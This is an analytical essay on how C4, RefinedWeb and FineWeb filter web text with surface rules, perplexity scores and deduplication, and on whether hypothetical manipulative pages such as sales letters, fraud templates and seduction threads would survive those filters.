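FineWeb's builders tested filters by training small models of about 1.7 billion parameters on differently filtered versions of the same snapshot. They tried C4's rules first. The model trained on data filtered with all of those rules matched C4's result on HellaSwag, the sentence-completion test on which C4 had been ahead.

The end-punctuation rule gave the largest improvement of any single rule, but it also removed around 30% of all tokens. The curly bracket rule removed 2.8% and the length rule 4.3%, and each gave a small improvement. The rules on placeholder text, JavaScript and policy notices each removed less than 0.5%. Together, all the rules except end punctuation removed about 7% and gave a larger improvement than the end-punctuation rule alone, so FineWeb kept them and dropped the end-punctuation rule.

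bpwl0121, in *why do you apply "All filters except the (very destructive) terminal_punct"*, a discussion on Hugging Face's site, asked about this choice, since the full set of rules had looked better in the team's own chart. A member of the team replied that FineWeb had its own punctuation rule, which scored 0.428 against 0.425 and removed less text.

The FineWeb team calculated more than fifty statistics for a better and a worse version of a 2013 snapshot to find its own rules. It looked for statistics on which the versions differed and set limits where the worse version had more pages. The worse version contained more advertisements, incoherent keyword lists and badly formatted text, so FineWeb's limits may catch advertising more often than other writing, though only when an advertisement's layout falls outside them.

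This produced sixteen candidate rules, which the team tested with models trained on 28 billion tokens. The scores in the table are average accuracy on tests of knowledge and common sense. FineWeb adopted the first three rules.

| Pages removed | Tokens removed | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 12% of lines or fewer end in punctuation | 10.14% | 42.85 |
| Too many characters in repeated lines | 12.47% | 42.78 |
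| At least 67% of lines are under 30 characters | 3.37% | 42.65 |
| At least half of lines are under 30 characters | 11.17% | 42.53 |
| Few lines end in punctuation, but not none | 5.82% | 42.72 |
| Frequent 2-, 3- or 4-word phrases, with stricter limits than Gopher's | 56.71% | 42.58 |
| Average line is under 56 characters | 6.48% | 42.12 |

The three adopted rules together removed about 22% of tokens and raised the average score by about 1%. The differences between candidates are tiny, however, and chance probably accounts for a good deal of them. Removing all pages with an average line under 56 characters gave one of the lowest scores in the experiment, while removing only half of those pages gave the highest, 42.93.

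FineWeb's punctuation rule is far less strict with informal writing than C4's. A thread keeps all its lines if just over one in eight ends in punctuation. Hugging Face found that the 12% limit removed mostly short lists and layout text such as "Home" and "Sign up". In the table, keeping pages without a single punctuated line cuts the loss from 10.14% to 5.82%, so those pages held about 4.3% of all tokens.

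### A limit of 10% or 1%?

The FineWeb paper gives two different limits for its rule on repeated lines. In the main text, the rule removes pages with at least 10% of their characters in repeated lines, half of Gopher's limit of 20%. The full list of experiments gives the limit as 0.01, or 1%. The reported share of tokens removed is 12.47% in both places.

Other figures from Hugging Face suggest that 1% is right. In two older snapshots, repeated lines held between 0.5% and 0.6% of all characters after ordinary deduplication, and about 1% in the worse versions. If pages with at least 10% repetition held 12.47% of the text, those pages alone would bring the overall share to at least 0.1 × 12.47%, or 1.25%, which is higher than any of the published averages. With a limit of 1%, the removed pages need to contribute only 0.12%, which is consistent with all of the averages. This is not proof, because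 the averages come from 2013 and 2015 and the removal rate comes from 2019.

The difference matters a lot for persuasion text. With a 10% limit, a 5,000-character page can have almost 500 characters in repeated lines, enough for several short quotations. One repeated sentence can get the same page removed if the limit is 1%.

### The sales letter

The sales letter has 4,500 words in 300 lines, or about 25,000 characters. Suppose it has 40 headings in capitals, averaging seven words, and ten one-word lines such as "Imagine." The line "Click here to order your copy!" appears once near the top and another 25 times further down.

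C4 deletes the 45 lines without end punctuation and the ten one-word lines. The other 245 lines stay, including any headings in capitals that end in an exclamation mark. The letter passes because it has well over the five sentences C4 requires.

The Gopher rules don't remove it either. The repeated invitation to order makes up 8% of the lines (25 of 300) and 3% of the characters (750 of 25,000), far below the limits of 30% and 20%.

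RefinedWeb's line corrections do remove the letter, because they flag 290 of its words: 280 in headings and ten in one-word lines. That is 6.4% of the letter, and the limit is 5%, or 225 words. With 30 headings instead of 40, the filter would flag 220 words and keep the letter without its headings, unless it also flagged "Click here to order your copy!" as a button.

FineWeb has no rule against capitals. The letter has plenty of punctuated lines and few short ones, but 3% of its characters are in repeated lines. FineWeb's limit for such characters is probably 1%, so the letter probably fails, though it would pass if the limit were 10%.

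Suppose the same copywriter explains the letter's methods in an article: how to invent a deadline, claim that only a few copies are left, and get the reader to agree to something small before asking for money. The article has the layout of the self-help specimen, with 1,800 words in 45 lines, normal capitals and no repeated lines. C4 cuts about seven lines, mostly headings, and keeps the rest. RefinedWeb's check for capitals and FineWeb's check for repetition remove nothing, so the article passes every rule. It is also more useful than the letter to someone who wants to deceive customers, because it explains why each trick works and how to adapt it.

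### The forum thread

The seduction thread has 900 words (about 4,800 characters) in 80 lines. Because of quotations, 12% of the characters are in repeated lines. Only 36 lines end in punctuation. C4's line rules delete the other 44, along with any punctuated lines that are too short, such as "lol." Long posts that explain a technique probably have more full stops than quick reactions, so the rules may keep a larger share of the instructions than of the chatter. This makes little difference in C4, because the banned-word list removes the whole thread.

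In RefinedWeb, the result depends on the length of the quotations. Suppose they total 112 words. If they are eight lines of fourteen words, the repeated ten-word phrases cover about 12% of the thread's characters, and the thread fails because the limit for phrases of that length is 10%. If they are sixteen lines of seven words, the thread contains no long repeated phrases, and it passes because the limit for seven-word phrases is 13%.

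The line corrections are a smaller danger. Six one-word replies and ten counters such as "3 likes" come to 26 words, well below the limit of 45. If extraction left "Log in to reply" under each of twenty posts, that would add 80 words and the page would fail.

FineWeb removes the thread under either limit, because 12% is above both 10% and 1%. Without the quotations, the thread would pass with its lower-case spelling, slang and obscenities intact, since it is well within the limits on punctuation and short lines. This weakens the hypothesis, because these rules don't measure crudeness, and the features they do measure vary between forums. A forum whose members write long posts and never quote anyone could keep most of its threads in FineWeb.

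### The other specimens

The table gives the results for all six pages, assuming that each one comes through extraction intact. It leaves out C4's banned words.

| Specimen | C4's line rules | RefinedWeb | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales letter | Passes, loses 55 of 300 lines | Fails because of its capital headings | Fails at 1%, passes at 10% |
| Self-help article on influence | Passes, loses about 7 of 45 lines | Passes | Passes |
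| Forum thread on seduction tactics | Passes, loses at least 44 of 80 lines | Fails with long quotations, passes with short ones | Fails |
| "Dark psychology" list article | Passes, loses about 21 of 60 lines | Passes | Passes, but only just if the limit is 1% |
| Fraud message template | Passes, loses about 1 of 12 lines | Passes | Passes |
| Charity page on coercive control | Passes, loses about 20 of 50 lines | Passes | Passes |

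The "dark psychology" article passes C4's filters, but C4 removes its numbered headings because they have no end punctuation, and keeps the paragraphs below them. The training text would still explain how to shower someone with affection and then withdraw it, but might not include the heading that names the tactic. In FineWeb, 1% of the article's characters are in repeated lines, so one more repeated sentence could cause the filter to remove the article.

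C4 and FineWeb would remove the fraud template as suspected code if its blanks were in curly brackets, as in some mailing software, instead of square brackets. Its capitals could also get it removed from RefinedWeb, which allows only 12 flagged words on a page of 250 words. Two seven-word warnings in capitals would exceed that limit, while the sales letter could have thirty headings of that length in capitals and stay within its own limit.

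The charity's page passes the RefinedWeb and FineWeb filters, but C4's line rules would remove 20 lines from it even if it contained no banned words. Most of those lines are bullet points, which on a page like this often list the warning signs. RefinedWeb could also delete the helpline number if it stands alone on a line, because that line would contain only digits.

### What the rules can't detect

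Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter (2025) argue in *FinerWeb-10BT* that rules like these often miss low-quality text and remove valuable text. They had GPT-4o mini label 20,000 FineWeb documents line by line, describing what was wrong with each poor line, and trained a classifier on the labels. Unlike a rule that counts characters, a model that reads the lines could in principle recognise that a page recommends deceit.

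If someone rewrote the charity's page as advice for abusers, "He checks your phone" would become "Check her phone", and "he may turn your friends against you" would become "turn her friends against her". If each line kept its punctuation and roughly its old length, all the surface rules would give the same result as before. The sales letter's author can get it past RefinedWeb's limit on capitals by retyping the headings in lower case, without changing any claims.

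## Filters that keep text resembling Wikipedia: perplexity

Perplexity filters depend on a page's wording, which surface rules almost entirely ignore, and they usually favour text that resembles Wikipedia. C4, RefinedWeb and FineWeb don't use them, but many other corpora have. They seem more likely than any surface rule to keep polished persuasion and drop crude forum talk.

### How to calculate perplexity

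A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *When Less is More*, define perplexity with a formula that, for a text of *n* tokens, comes to

PPL = exp[ −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *n* ]

where *p*₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first token, *p*₂ the probability it gave to the second token after the first, and so on. A perplexity of 100 means that, on average, the model gave the token that actually came next a chance of 1 in 100. The average is geometric, so one very unlikely token can raise the score a lot.

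Suppose a model trained on an encyclopedia gives the four words of "The river flows north" chances of 1 in 10, 1 in 500, 1 in 20 and 1 in 10. Multiplying 10, 500, 20 and 10 gives 1,000,000, and the fourth root of that, about 32, is the sentence's perplexity. If the words of "river goes kinda north" have chances of 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10, the product is a trillion and the perplexity is 1,000. The second sentence means nearly the same thing as the first but scores about thirty times worse.

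These probabilities are invented, but real models produce similar gaps. In the documentation for Hugging Face's *KenLM models*, a model trained on English Wikipedia assigns "I am very perplexed" a perplexity of 341 and "im hella trippin" a perplexity of 46,794.

### CCNet and the corpora that used its method

For CCNet, Wenzek and colleagues used a 5-gram model, which predicts each token from the four before it and so can't capture an argument that runs from one sentence to the next. The model is little more than a table of how often short sequences of tokens occur in Wikipedia, with Kneser-Ney smoothing to give unseen sequences a small probability instead of zero.

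The main advantage of perplexity filtering is its low cost. In *Rethinking KenLM*, Kim, Ha and colleagues (2024) scored 211 million web pages with a similar model in 37 minutes on one rented machine, for an estimated $1.42.

CCNet's head, middle and tail were equal in size, so a mediocre page could reach the head if enough other pages were worse. If a developer keeps only the head, any kind of page that always lands there triples its share of the corpus. If the developer keeps the head and the middle, a kind of page can grow to at most 1.5 times its original share.

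Wenzek and colleagues compared the usefulness of the thirds by training word vectors (lists of numbers that represent words) on each and testing them on analogies. The English vectors scored 77.9 when trained on the head, 74.2 on the middle and 62.0 on the tail, so the middle was nearly as good as the head and the tail was clearly worse.

Unlike CCNet, some projects deleted pages based on these scores. *CCMatrix* (2019), a collection of matching sentences in different languages, kept only documents with low perplexity. ROOTS, the corpus behind the multilingual model BLOOM, also went through a perplexity filter. Kim and colleagues list RedPajama, CulturaX (a multilingual corpus) and OBELICS (web pages with their images) among the projects that used models trained on Wikipedia. In *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024), Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA set a perplexity limit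 of 5,000 for English pages, using a model trained on several sources they considered good. A limit set for one model can't be reused for another, because each model gives the same page a different score.

### What the score would do to the specimens

The features listed for the six specimen pages aren't enough to calculate perplexity, so the last column below is an educated guess at how a filter trained on Wikipedia would treat each page.

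| Specimen | What lowers its perplexity | What raises it | Likely third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales letter | Short, common words in full sentences | Product name, constant appeals to "you" | Middle |
| Self-help article on influence | Fluent, edited prose | Advice addressed to "you" | Head or middle |
| Forum thread on seduction tactics | Some ordinary short words | Slang, in-group jargon, misspellings, obscenities | Tail |
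| "Dark psychology" list article | Plain prose | Invented names for the tactics | Head or middle |
| Fraud message template | Formal stock phrases | Blanks in square brackets | Middle |
| Charity page on coercive control | Plain, edited prose | Bullet points that aren't full sentences | Head or middle |

Slang raises the thread's perplexity far more than the product name raises the sales letter's. Suppose the model gives each slang token a thousandth of the probability it would give an ordinary word. If one token in ten is slang, the thread's perplexity doubles, because 1,000 to the power of 0.1 is about 2. If the product name is just as unlikely but makes up only one token in a hundred, the letter's perplexity rises by 7%.

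Perplexity doesn't depend on whether a text is true or what its writer wants the reader to do. "This offer ends at midnight" has the same perplexity on a site where the offer really ends as on one where the deadline resets every night. The self-help article might explain that people who have granted a small favour find it harder to refuse a large one, and the charity's page might warn that a controlling partner begins with small demands for the same reason. Both are fluent English about everyday subjects, and a model that predicts each token from the previous four can't distinguish the page meant to protect people from the other. If a cut-off did separate them, the cause would probably be something like the charity's unfinished bullet points.

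A manual is more likely to survive a filter that favors text resembling Wikipedia if it describes tactics instead of instructing the reader, because encyclopedia articles rarely give orders. "Make her doubt her own memory" is less like Wikipedia than "The manipulator makes the victim doubt her own memory", although a reader could learn the tactic from either.

### Sexual words and hateful views

Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, measured how a CCNet-style score treats sexual and hateful content. They sorted 5.8 million pages from the November and December 2020 snapshot into thirds by perplexity and looked for both kinds of content in each third. They detected hate in three ways: with a list of terms, with HateSonar (a fairly simple statistical classifier) and with DELIMIT (a neural network trained on social media). The last column below is calculated from their percentages.

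| Pages flagged for | All pages | Lowest-perplexity third | Highest-perplexity third | Enrichment factor if only the lowest third stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three or more sexual terms | 1.36% | 0.42% | 3.11% | 0.31 |
| Three or more hate terms | 6.38% | 6.19% | 8.26% | 0.97 |
| Hate speech (HateSonar) | 4.02% | 3.47% | 5.09% | 0.86 |
| Hate speech (DELIMIT) | 5.24% | 5.77% | 5.66% | 1.10 |

Sexual pages were seven times as common in the worst third as in the best. A filter that kept only the best third would have kept about 10% of the sexual pages, compared with 33% of all pages. The differences were much smaller for hate speech, which, as measured by DELIMIT, was slightly more common in the best third than in the whole sample.

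The likely reason is that explicit sexual pages use a distinctive vocabulary, while people can express contempt for a group in sober, essay-like prose. HateSonar, for example, flagged debates about racial supremacy. Writing about manipulation can take either form. A seduction thread full of obscenities should do about as badly as the sexual pages, and a calm article on exploiting guilt should do at least as well as the hateful essays. This argument is by analogy, and the hate detectors make many mistakes, but it draws on millions of real pages and supports both halves of the hypothesis for corpora that use this filter.

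### Agreement with other judgements of quality

Perplexity might still be a fair stand-in for broader quality. Parmar and colleagues compared their perplexity scores with a classifier that sorted pages into high, medium and low quality, and reported high agreement on which pages were good or bad.

Perplexity and the classifier both measure fluency, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The classifier learned from 25,000 pages labelled by human annotators, whose instructions were mostly about form. High-quality text had to be grammatical, coherent and free of boilerplate, and the only requirement about substance was "useful content". Lewd, profane or toxic text automatically counted as low quality, but the instructions did not require annotators to mark down a well-written page for recommending deceit.

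Kim and colleagues compared perplexity with FineWeb-Edu's score for educational value. They took the pages that scored at least 2.5 and counted how many a perplexity filter would keep. The 30% of pages with the lowest perplexity under a Wikipedia model contained 55% of these educational pages, and the lowest 60% contained 85%. Random selections of the same sizes would have contained about 30% and 60%. The two measures therefore overlap, but a filter that discarded the 40% of pages with the highest perplexity would lose about one educational page in seven.

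Kim and colleagues also showed two passages that got past a model trained on academic papers and artificial textbooks. One was an advertisement for online casinos. They explain that advertising is usually polite, so a model trained only on good text can accept it. This advertisement wasn't well written, though, and said that withdrawals could take three days "to get approve". The other was a rambling, chatty story. Both suggest that the filter is looser than the hypothesis assumes, since text can pass without much polish.

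### Keeping the middle or the top

Marion and colleagues tested the assumption made so far, that developers should keep the pages with the lowest perplexity. They scored a sample of the May 2022 snapshot and trained small models on the bottom, middle or top of the perplexity range. Models trained on the middle did best, and those trained on the lowest-perplexity text did worst. When the researchers used a Wikipedia model for scoring, their best result came from keeping the middle 70%, which discards the 15% of text most like Wikipedia and the 15% least like it.

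The passages they printed help explain why. Fluency again mattered more than whether a text was sales copy. Judging by the passages' order, the text easiest for a large web-trained model to predict was legal boilerplate, such as terms of use. With the Wikipedia model, the lowest-perplexity group seems to include a clinic's advertisement for weight-loss surgery, while a garbled text about online betting is in the highest.

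In *Perplexed by Perplexity* (2024), Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter model on a random part of the dataset they wanted to filter, rather than on good writing. A high score therefore means that a text is hard to predict from other text in its dataset, whether or not it resembles Wikipedia. They tried several score ranges on the Pile, which combines 22 sources and is 16% general web text, and on Dolma, which is 81% Common Crawl.

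| Dataset | Best half to keep | Average score without filtering | Average score with filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Highest perplexity | 18.63 | 20.67 |
| Dolma | Middle | 19.20 | 19.79 |

The scores are for models with 3 billion parameters on 33 question-answering tasks, and are adjusted so that random guessing gets zero. The gain on Dolma is small.

Filtering the Pile this way nearly doubled the share of its two general web sources and cut the shares of code and scientific papers by at least two thirds. A filter that keeps half of a dataset can at most double a source's share, so almost all of the web text must have survived. A seduction thread would probably have survived too, and its strange wording would have helped. In Dolma, a filter that keeps the middle half by perplexity would remove both the most eccentric threads and the most formulaic sales copy.

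Ankner and colleagues also found a problem with Marion and colleagues' main measure of success, how well the finished models predicted ordinary web text. In Ankner and colleagues' experiments, filtering made the models worse at predicting that text but improved their answers. This weakens the general case for the middle range, but not the finding that the best range depends on the dataset.

### Training the model on bad text

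A developer can also train the small model on the kind of text to be removed, so that a low perplexity counts against a page. Jansen, Tong and colleagues (2022) did this in *Perplexed by Quality*, using 23,702 pages labelled as adult content in OSCAR, a multilingual corpus made from Common Crawl. In a test on labelled pages, the method had an F1 score of 99%. It flagged about 1% of a further gigabyte of OSCAR, which is at least plausible, while a classifier they had trained on tweets flagged 75%.

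The 99% is less impressive than it looks. The model caught all 28 pages already labelled as adult in a file that had supplied training pages, but only 4 of 31 in a file it had not trained on, where it also flagged 1,225 other pages. (These figures treat two column headings in the published table as swapped, which they appear to be, because only that reading fits the 1% that the model flagged.) Jansen and colleagues suggest that the model had learned only the kinds of adult content in the files they trained it on. Their cut-off, a perplexity of just 13.5, also suggests this. A simple model like this should reach that level only on text it has nearly memorised, so many of the pages it caught were probably close copies of pages it had learned from.

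If someone trained such a model on manipulation playbooks, the fraud template would be the easiest text to catch, because hundreds of sites carry nearly the same words. The model would also flag sites that post the template as a warning. It would probably miss a newly written "dark psychology" article. If it did flag one, it might also flag the charity's page, since the two describe the same behaviour.

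Kim and colleagues combined both approaches by training one model on good text and another on a million tweets and about 776,000 spam messages. They put the two models' scores on a common scale, multiplied the good model's score by 0.7 and the bad model's by 0.3, and subtracted the second from the first. The best-scoring 30% of pages contained 82% of the educational ones, up from 71% with the good model alone, and the combined filter caught the casino advertisement. Adding hate speech and profanity to the bad examples made the results slightly worse, perhaps because such text is so unlike most web pages.

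This is the only version of perplexity filtering described here that should work against sales letters and fraud messages, because spam is full of both. Kim and colleagues didn't measure how much advertising it removed. It would probably not remove the self-help article, which doesn't resemble spam or a tweet.

### What has replaced it

Developers of large English corpora have mostly moved on to learned classifiers such as those behind FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, but perplexity is still used for narrower jobs. *BhashaKritika* (2025), a collection of machine-written training text in Indian languages, set its limits at the 80th percentile of a sample known to be good, so a fifth of that sample would have failed. It then loosened the limits for languages in which the filter was rejecting too much good writing. *SynthCoder* (2025), a project on code completion, discards the 5% of examples with the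 lowest perplexity and the 5% with the highest. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) proposes a faster substitute for perplexity.

Replacing a perplexity filter with a classifier may not change which pages survive, because a classifier trained on well-edited examples could favor the same style as a language model trained on Wikipedia. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) raises this concern in its title.

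## Removing duplicate pages and passages

Deduplication compares pages with one another, whereas blocklists, surface rules and perplexity filters assess each page on its own. Whether a fraud message survives deduplication therefore depends on how many other sites carry it and how closely their copies match. Deduplication in C4 targets repeated sentences, in FineWeb near-identical pages, and in RefinedWeb both near-identical pages and repeated passages.

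### Three-sentence spans in C4

C4 keeps only one copy of any run of three sentences that occurs more than once. If several hundred sites post a 15-sentence fraud template word for word, C4 keeps roughly one copy of it.

The match has to be exact. If a fraudster changes one word in the eighth sentence, the three runs that include that sentence no longer match, but all the others do, so the rule deletes everything except the eighth sentence. If the fraudster changes a word in every third sentence, no run matches and the rule deletes nothing.

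This assumes that the runs overlap and that the rule works as Raffel and colleagues describe it. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, 2021) say that C4 removed repeated paragraphs, and the FineWeb paper mentions windows of three lines. Under all three descriptions, changing a word keeps some of the text around it from being removed.

Lee and colleagues searched the finished C4 for duplicates its rule had missed. About 3% of pages were near-duplicates, and 7.18% of tokens were in passages of at least 50 tokens that also appeared elsewhere. One 61-word text about wedding decorations appeared 61,036 times. It has only two sentences, so C4's rule presumably missed it wherever the neighbouring sentences differed. Many of the near-duplicate pages were computer-generated, such as two flight advertisements that differed only in details like the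 airports, countries and months.

### How MinHash finds near-duplicate pages

RefinedWeb and FineWeb use MinHash, which estimates how similar two pages are without comparing their full text. The program lists every run of five consecutive words or tokens on each page. The similarity *s* of two pages is the number of runs they share, divided by the number of distinct runs across both pages.

A hash function then turns each run into an effectively random number, and the program stores only the smallest number for each page. Every run on either page is equally likely to get the smallest number overall. The two stored numbers match only if the run with that smallest number appears on both pages, which has probability *s*.

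The program repeats this with many hash functions and divides the results into *r* buckets of *b* numbers each. Two pages count as duplicates if they agree on every number in at least one bucket. The probability of a match follows in four steps:

- the pages agree on all *b* numbers in a given bucket with probability *s*^*b*;
- they disagree somewhere in that bucket with probability 1 − *s*^*b*;
- they disagree somewhere in every bucket with probability (1 − *s*^*b*)^*r*;
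- they therefore match in at least one bucket with probability 1 − (1 − *s*^*b*)^*r*.

RefinedWeb uses 9,000 hash functions, split into 450 buckets of 20. If two pages have a similarity of 0.75, the probability that they match in a given bucket is 0.75^20, or about 0.0032. The probability that they match in at least one bucket is 1 − 0.9968^450, or about 76%. The main text of the RefinedWeb paper gives 20 buckets of 450, but this must be a mistake, because MinHash would then miss about four in five pairs of pages that are 99% similar.

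FineWeb uses 14 buckets of 8 numbers, which takes far less computation but gives a less sharp cut-off.

| Similarity of two pages | Chance of a match in RefinedWeb | Chance of a match in FineWeb |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2% | 21% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 56% |
| 0.75 | 76% | 77% |
| 0.8 | 99.4% | 92% |
| 0.85 | Almost 100% | 98.8% |

Both corpora group matching pages into clusters and keep one page from each cluster at random. If page A matches B and B matches C, all three join the same cluster, even if A and C have little in common. So if a series of fraudsters each edit a scam message slightly, only one version may remain.

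Lee and colleagues, who developed RefinedWeb's version of the method, also checked the text of matching pages and discarded false matches. Penedo and colleagues skipped this check for RefinedWeb because they had plenty of text and cared more about finding every duplicate.

### Repeated passages in RefinedWeb

MinHash misses a passage copied into an otherwise different page, so RefinedWeb runs a second search on the pages that MinHash leaves. The search program joins these pages into one long sequence and sorts every position in it by the text that follows. Identical passages end up side by side in the sorted list, so the program only needs to compare neighbours.

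The program deletes any passage of at least 50 tokens (roughly 38 words) that it finds more than once, ignoring differences in capitals and punctuation. It deletes every copy, whereas MinHash keeps one copy of a duplicated page. If fewer than 20 characters of a page remain, the program deletes the whole page.

Penedo and colleagues also tried dropping every page that contained a repeated passage. Small models trained on the remaining pages scored slightly higher on average (47.9 against 47.1), but this method would have left too little text for a corpus of five trillion tokens. It would also have removed entire pages that warn about fraud if they quoted a repeated scam message, whereas cutting only the repeated passage keeps the advice around it.

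Removing repeated passages can also delete a warning about a scam while keeping the scam message. If a consumer site posts a hundred different scam messages with the same 60-word warning under each one, RefinedWeb may delete the warning because it repeats and keep the messages. Lee and colleagues raise a similar concern about attribution, which often repeats from page to page and could be deleted while the text it belongs to stays.

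In a published example from RefinedWeb, two pages share a passage of Google's advice on when a site may legitimately redirect its visitors. One of the pages also lists examples of "sneaky redirects", which send visitors somewhere they didn't expect. Deleting the shared passage removes the explanation of legitimate use but leaves the sneaky examples.

### Why some exact copies survive

RefinedWeb was too large to deduplicate at once, so its builders split the crawl into 100 parts, each with a hundredth of every snapshot, and deduplicated each part separately. A copied passage therefore survives if no other copy is in the same part.

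Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, calculate how many copies this leaves. If *C* copies fall at random into *N* parts, each of the other *C* − 1 copies avoids a given copy's part with probability 1 − 1/*N*. The expected number of survivors is therefore

*C* × (1 − 1/*N*)^(*C* − 1)

With 100 parts, if a passage has 10 copies, about 9 survive. About 37 survive out of 100 copies, 15 out of 300 and almost none out of 1,000. A fraud template that appears unchanged on a thousand different pages would probably disappear from RefinedWeb, but one that appears on ten pages would lose only about one copy.

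If the template is the only text on each page, MinHash removes all but one copy in each part before the second search runs. The second search then finds nothing to delete, unless the same part also contains a page that quotes the template. If 300 pages contained only the template, about 95 copies would remain, because roughly 95 of the 100 parts would contain at least one of those pages.

### A fraud template and a syndicated article

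The table below gives estimates of how many copies survive deduplication in four cases. The estimates assume that the crawler visits each page once, that the copies are spread randomly across RefinedWeb's parts, and that every page passes the other filters. The self-help article has 1,800 words, and each of the 40 sites that republish it adds about 150 words of its own.

| Text | C4 | RefinedWeb | FineWeb |
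|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud template alone on 300 pages | 1 | About 95 | 1 |
| Fraud template quoted in 300 different pages of 1,000 words | 1 | About 15 | 300 |
| The same 300 pages, but each changes a word in every sentence of the template | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Self-help article on 40 sites | 1 | About 33 | 1 |

FineWeb keeps all 300 quotations because MinHash compares whole pages, and these pages have little in common besides the quotation. FineWeb does not search separately for repeated passages.

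Rewording has less effect when the template fills the page. A 250-word message contains 246 runs of five words, and changing one word alters up to five of them. Filling in a name, an amount and a deadline changes 15 runs, so two versions still share 231 of their 261 distinct runs, a similarity of 0.89. Deduplication in both RefinedWeb and FineWeb almost always detects this match. Changing ten well-spaced words lowers the similarity to 0.66, and the chance of a match falls to 11% in RefinedWeb and 41% in FineWeb. These figures are for a single pair of pages, and chains of matches make removal more likely in a large family of copies.

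When a message is repeated inside longer pages, about six well-spaced changes to its wording are enough to stop RefinedWeb's deduplication from removing any of it, because no unchanged stretch reaches 50 tokens. With fewer changes, deduplication removes the unchanged stretches of 50 tokens or more and leaves fragments around the altered words.

The 40 copies of the self-help article have a similarity of about 0.86, so MinHash matches nearly all of them as duplicates. RefinedWeb still keeps about 33 because it removes duplicates within each part of the crawl separately, and most copies are the only one in their part. If an editor cuts the article to 1,200 words and adds nothing, its similarity to the original is only 0.67, and FineWeb matches the two versions 42% of the time.

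None of these methods can detect a copy of an article that has been retold in new words. Hugging Face points out that its deduplication matches only words and characters, not meaning. "Dark psychology" sites can therefore repeat the same dozen tricks in hundreds of reworded articles, and deduplication will treat each one as original text.

The effect of deduplication weakens the hypothesis that filters keep polished persuasion and drop crude forum talk. FineWeb's deduplication kept 20 of every 36 tokens, so text with no near-duplicate in its own snapshot, such as a seduction thread found on only one forum, grew to 1.8 times its earlier share of the dataset (36/20). A self-help article that kept one copy in 40 fell to 0.045 times its earlier share (1.8/40). Websites presumably republish polished articles more often than forum threads, so deduplication probably removes more copies of the polished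 text, though it rarely removes every copy.

### What the largest clusters contain

Manipulation text probably makes up little of what deduplication removes. In the RefinedWeb paper, Penedo and colleagues list the eight largest clusters that MinHash found, each with hundreds of thousands of pages:

- a notice that a WordPress plugin adds to site maps;
- a request to turn on JavaScript;
- a shop's message offering help to customers with disabilities;
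- a cookie notice;
- a page offering a web address for sale;
- pages from the Metropolitan Opera's shop, which share a long footer;
- shop pages on more than 80 sites with the same section about sports merchandise;
- daily box-office figures.

The shop pages and the address for sale are commercial, but they contain delivery terms and standard notices rather than pressure or deceit. Lee and colleagues also found that the sites with the most near-duplicates in C4 tended to sell many similar products and use the same template to describe them all.

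When Lee and colleagues had a model trained on the original C4 generate text without a prompt, 1.9% of its tokens belonged to long passages copied from the training data. The figure was below 0.2% for models trained on C4 after either kind of deduplication. Most of the copied passages seemed to come from advertisements, so deduplication probably makes models less likely to repeat sales copy word for word.

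Wang and colleagues inspected passages that were still repeated after MinHash deduplication. The most frequent were mainly website templates, legal notices, automatic messages and advertisements. Passages that appeared only a few times were more varied and included ordinary paragraphs, quotations and reposts. A self-help article that a few blogs have republished would belong with these rarer passages.

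### Why FineWeb treats each snapshot separately

Hugging Face first tried to deduplicate all 96 snapshots together. It started with the newest and worked backwards, removing any page that matched one in a snapshot it had already processed. This deleted up to 90% of the data in the oldest snapshots and left 4 trillion tokens. But a model trained on 350 billion of those tokens did hardly better than one trained on data that had not been deduplicated, and much worse than one trained on RefinedWeb.

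To find out why, the team looked at a snapshot from late 2013. Global deduplication had kept about 31 billion of its tokens and removed about 460 billion. The team deduplicated the removed text on its own, which left 171 billion tokens, then trained one model on those and another on the kept text. The model trained on the removed text did better. The kept text was heavy with advertisements, and the team later used it as the worse version of the 2013 snapshot when looking for its surface rules.

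If a good article from 2013 was still online in 2023, deduplication deleted the old copy because a newer one existed. The older pages it kept had no match in any later snapshot and were apparently worse on average.

The team then deduplicated each snapshot separately. This left 20 trillion tokens, and a model trained on a sample of them matched one trained on RefinedWeb. Penedo and colleagues suggest that most of the benefit comes from removing clusters of hundreds of thousands of duplicate pages, and that removing duplicates from clusters of fewer than about 100 can do harm.

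They also tried four lighter methods on the 20 trillion tokens, and all of them made the models worse.

| What the method kept across all snapshots | Tokens removed | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| One page per web address | 71.5% | 5.6 trillion |
| One copy of each line | 77.8% | 4.4 trillion |
| One copy of each line of at least ten words, dropping pages left with fewer than three sentences | 85% | 2.9 trillion |
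| One copy of each run of three lines, treating all numbers as the same | 80.9% | 3.7 trillion |

These experiments might underestimate the harm from repetition, because training on 350 billion of 20 trillion tokens leaves out many of the copies. In a simulation where all 100 snapshots were identical, a sample of one billion tokens contained almost no repeated pages, while in a sample of one trillion most pages appeared several times. The experiments support FineWeb's choice for small training runs but provide weaker support for it when a model is trained on the whole corpus.

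### Pages that stay online for years

Because FineWeb deduplicates each snapshot separately, a page can appear once for every snapshot that includes it. Crawlers often revisit the same pages. *CCAligned* (2019), a collection of matching web pages in different languages, started with 169.4 billion pages from 68 snapshots. Keeping one page per web address left 29.6 billion, an average of almost six captures per address.

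FineWeb-Edu inherits these copies. Su and colleagues estimate that only about 0.2 trillion of its 1.3 trillion tokens would remain after global deduplication. In *Zyda-2*, Tokpanov, Glorioso and colleagues (2024) also found that about 80% of FineWeb-Edu was internal duplicates, and that removing them had only a small effect on their models.

No study seems to have counted these repeats by genre, but some kinds of page are probably repeated more than others. Self-help articles, charity pages, "dark psychology" lists and archived forum threads can stay online unchanged for a decade. Fraud sites may disappear within weeks, and sellers may take down sales letters when the product stops selling. FineWeb can contain 72,000 words from an 1,800-word self-help article captured in 40 snapshots, compared with 250 words from a fraud message captured in one.

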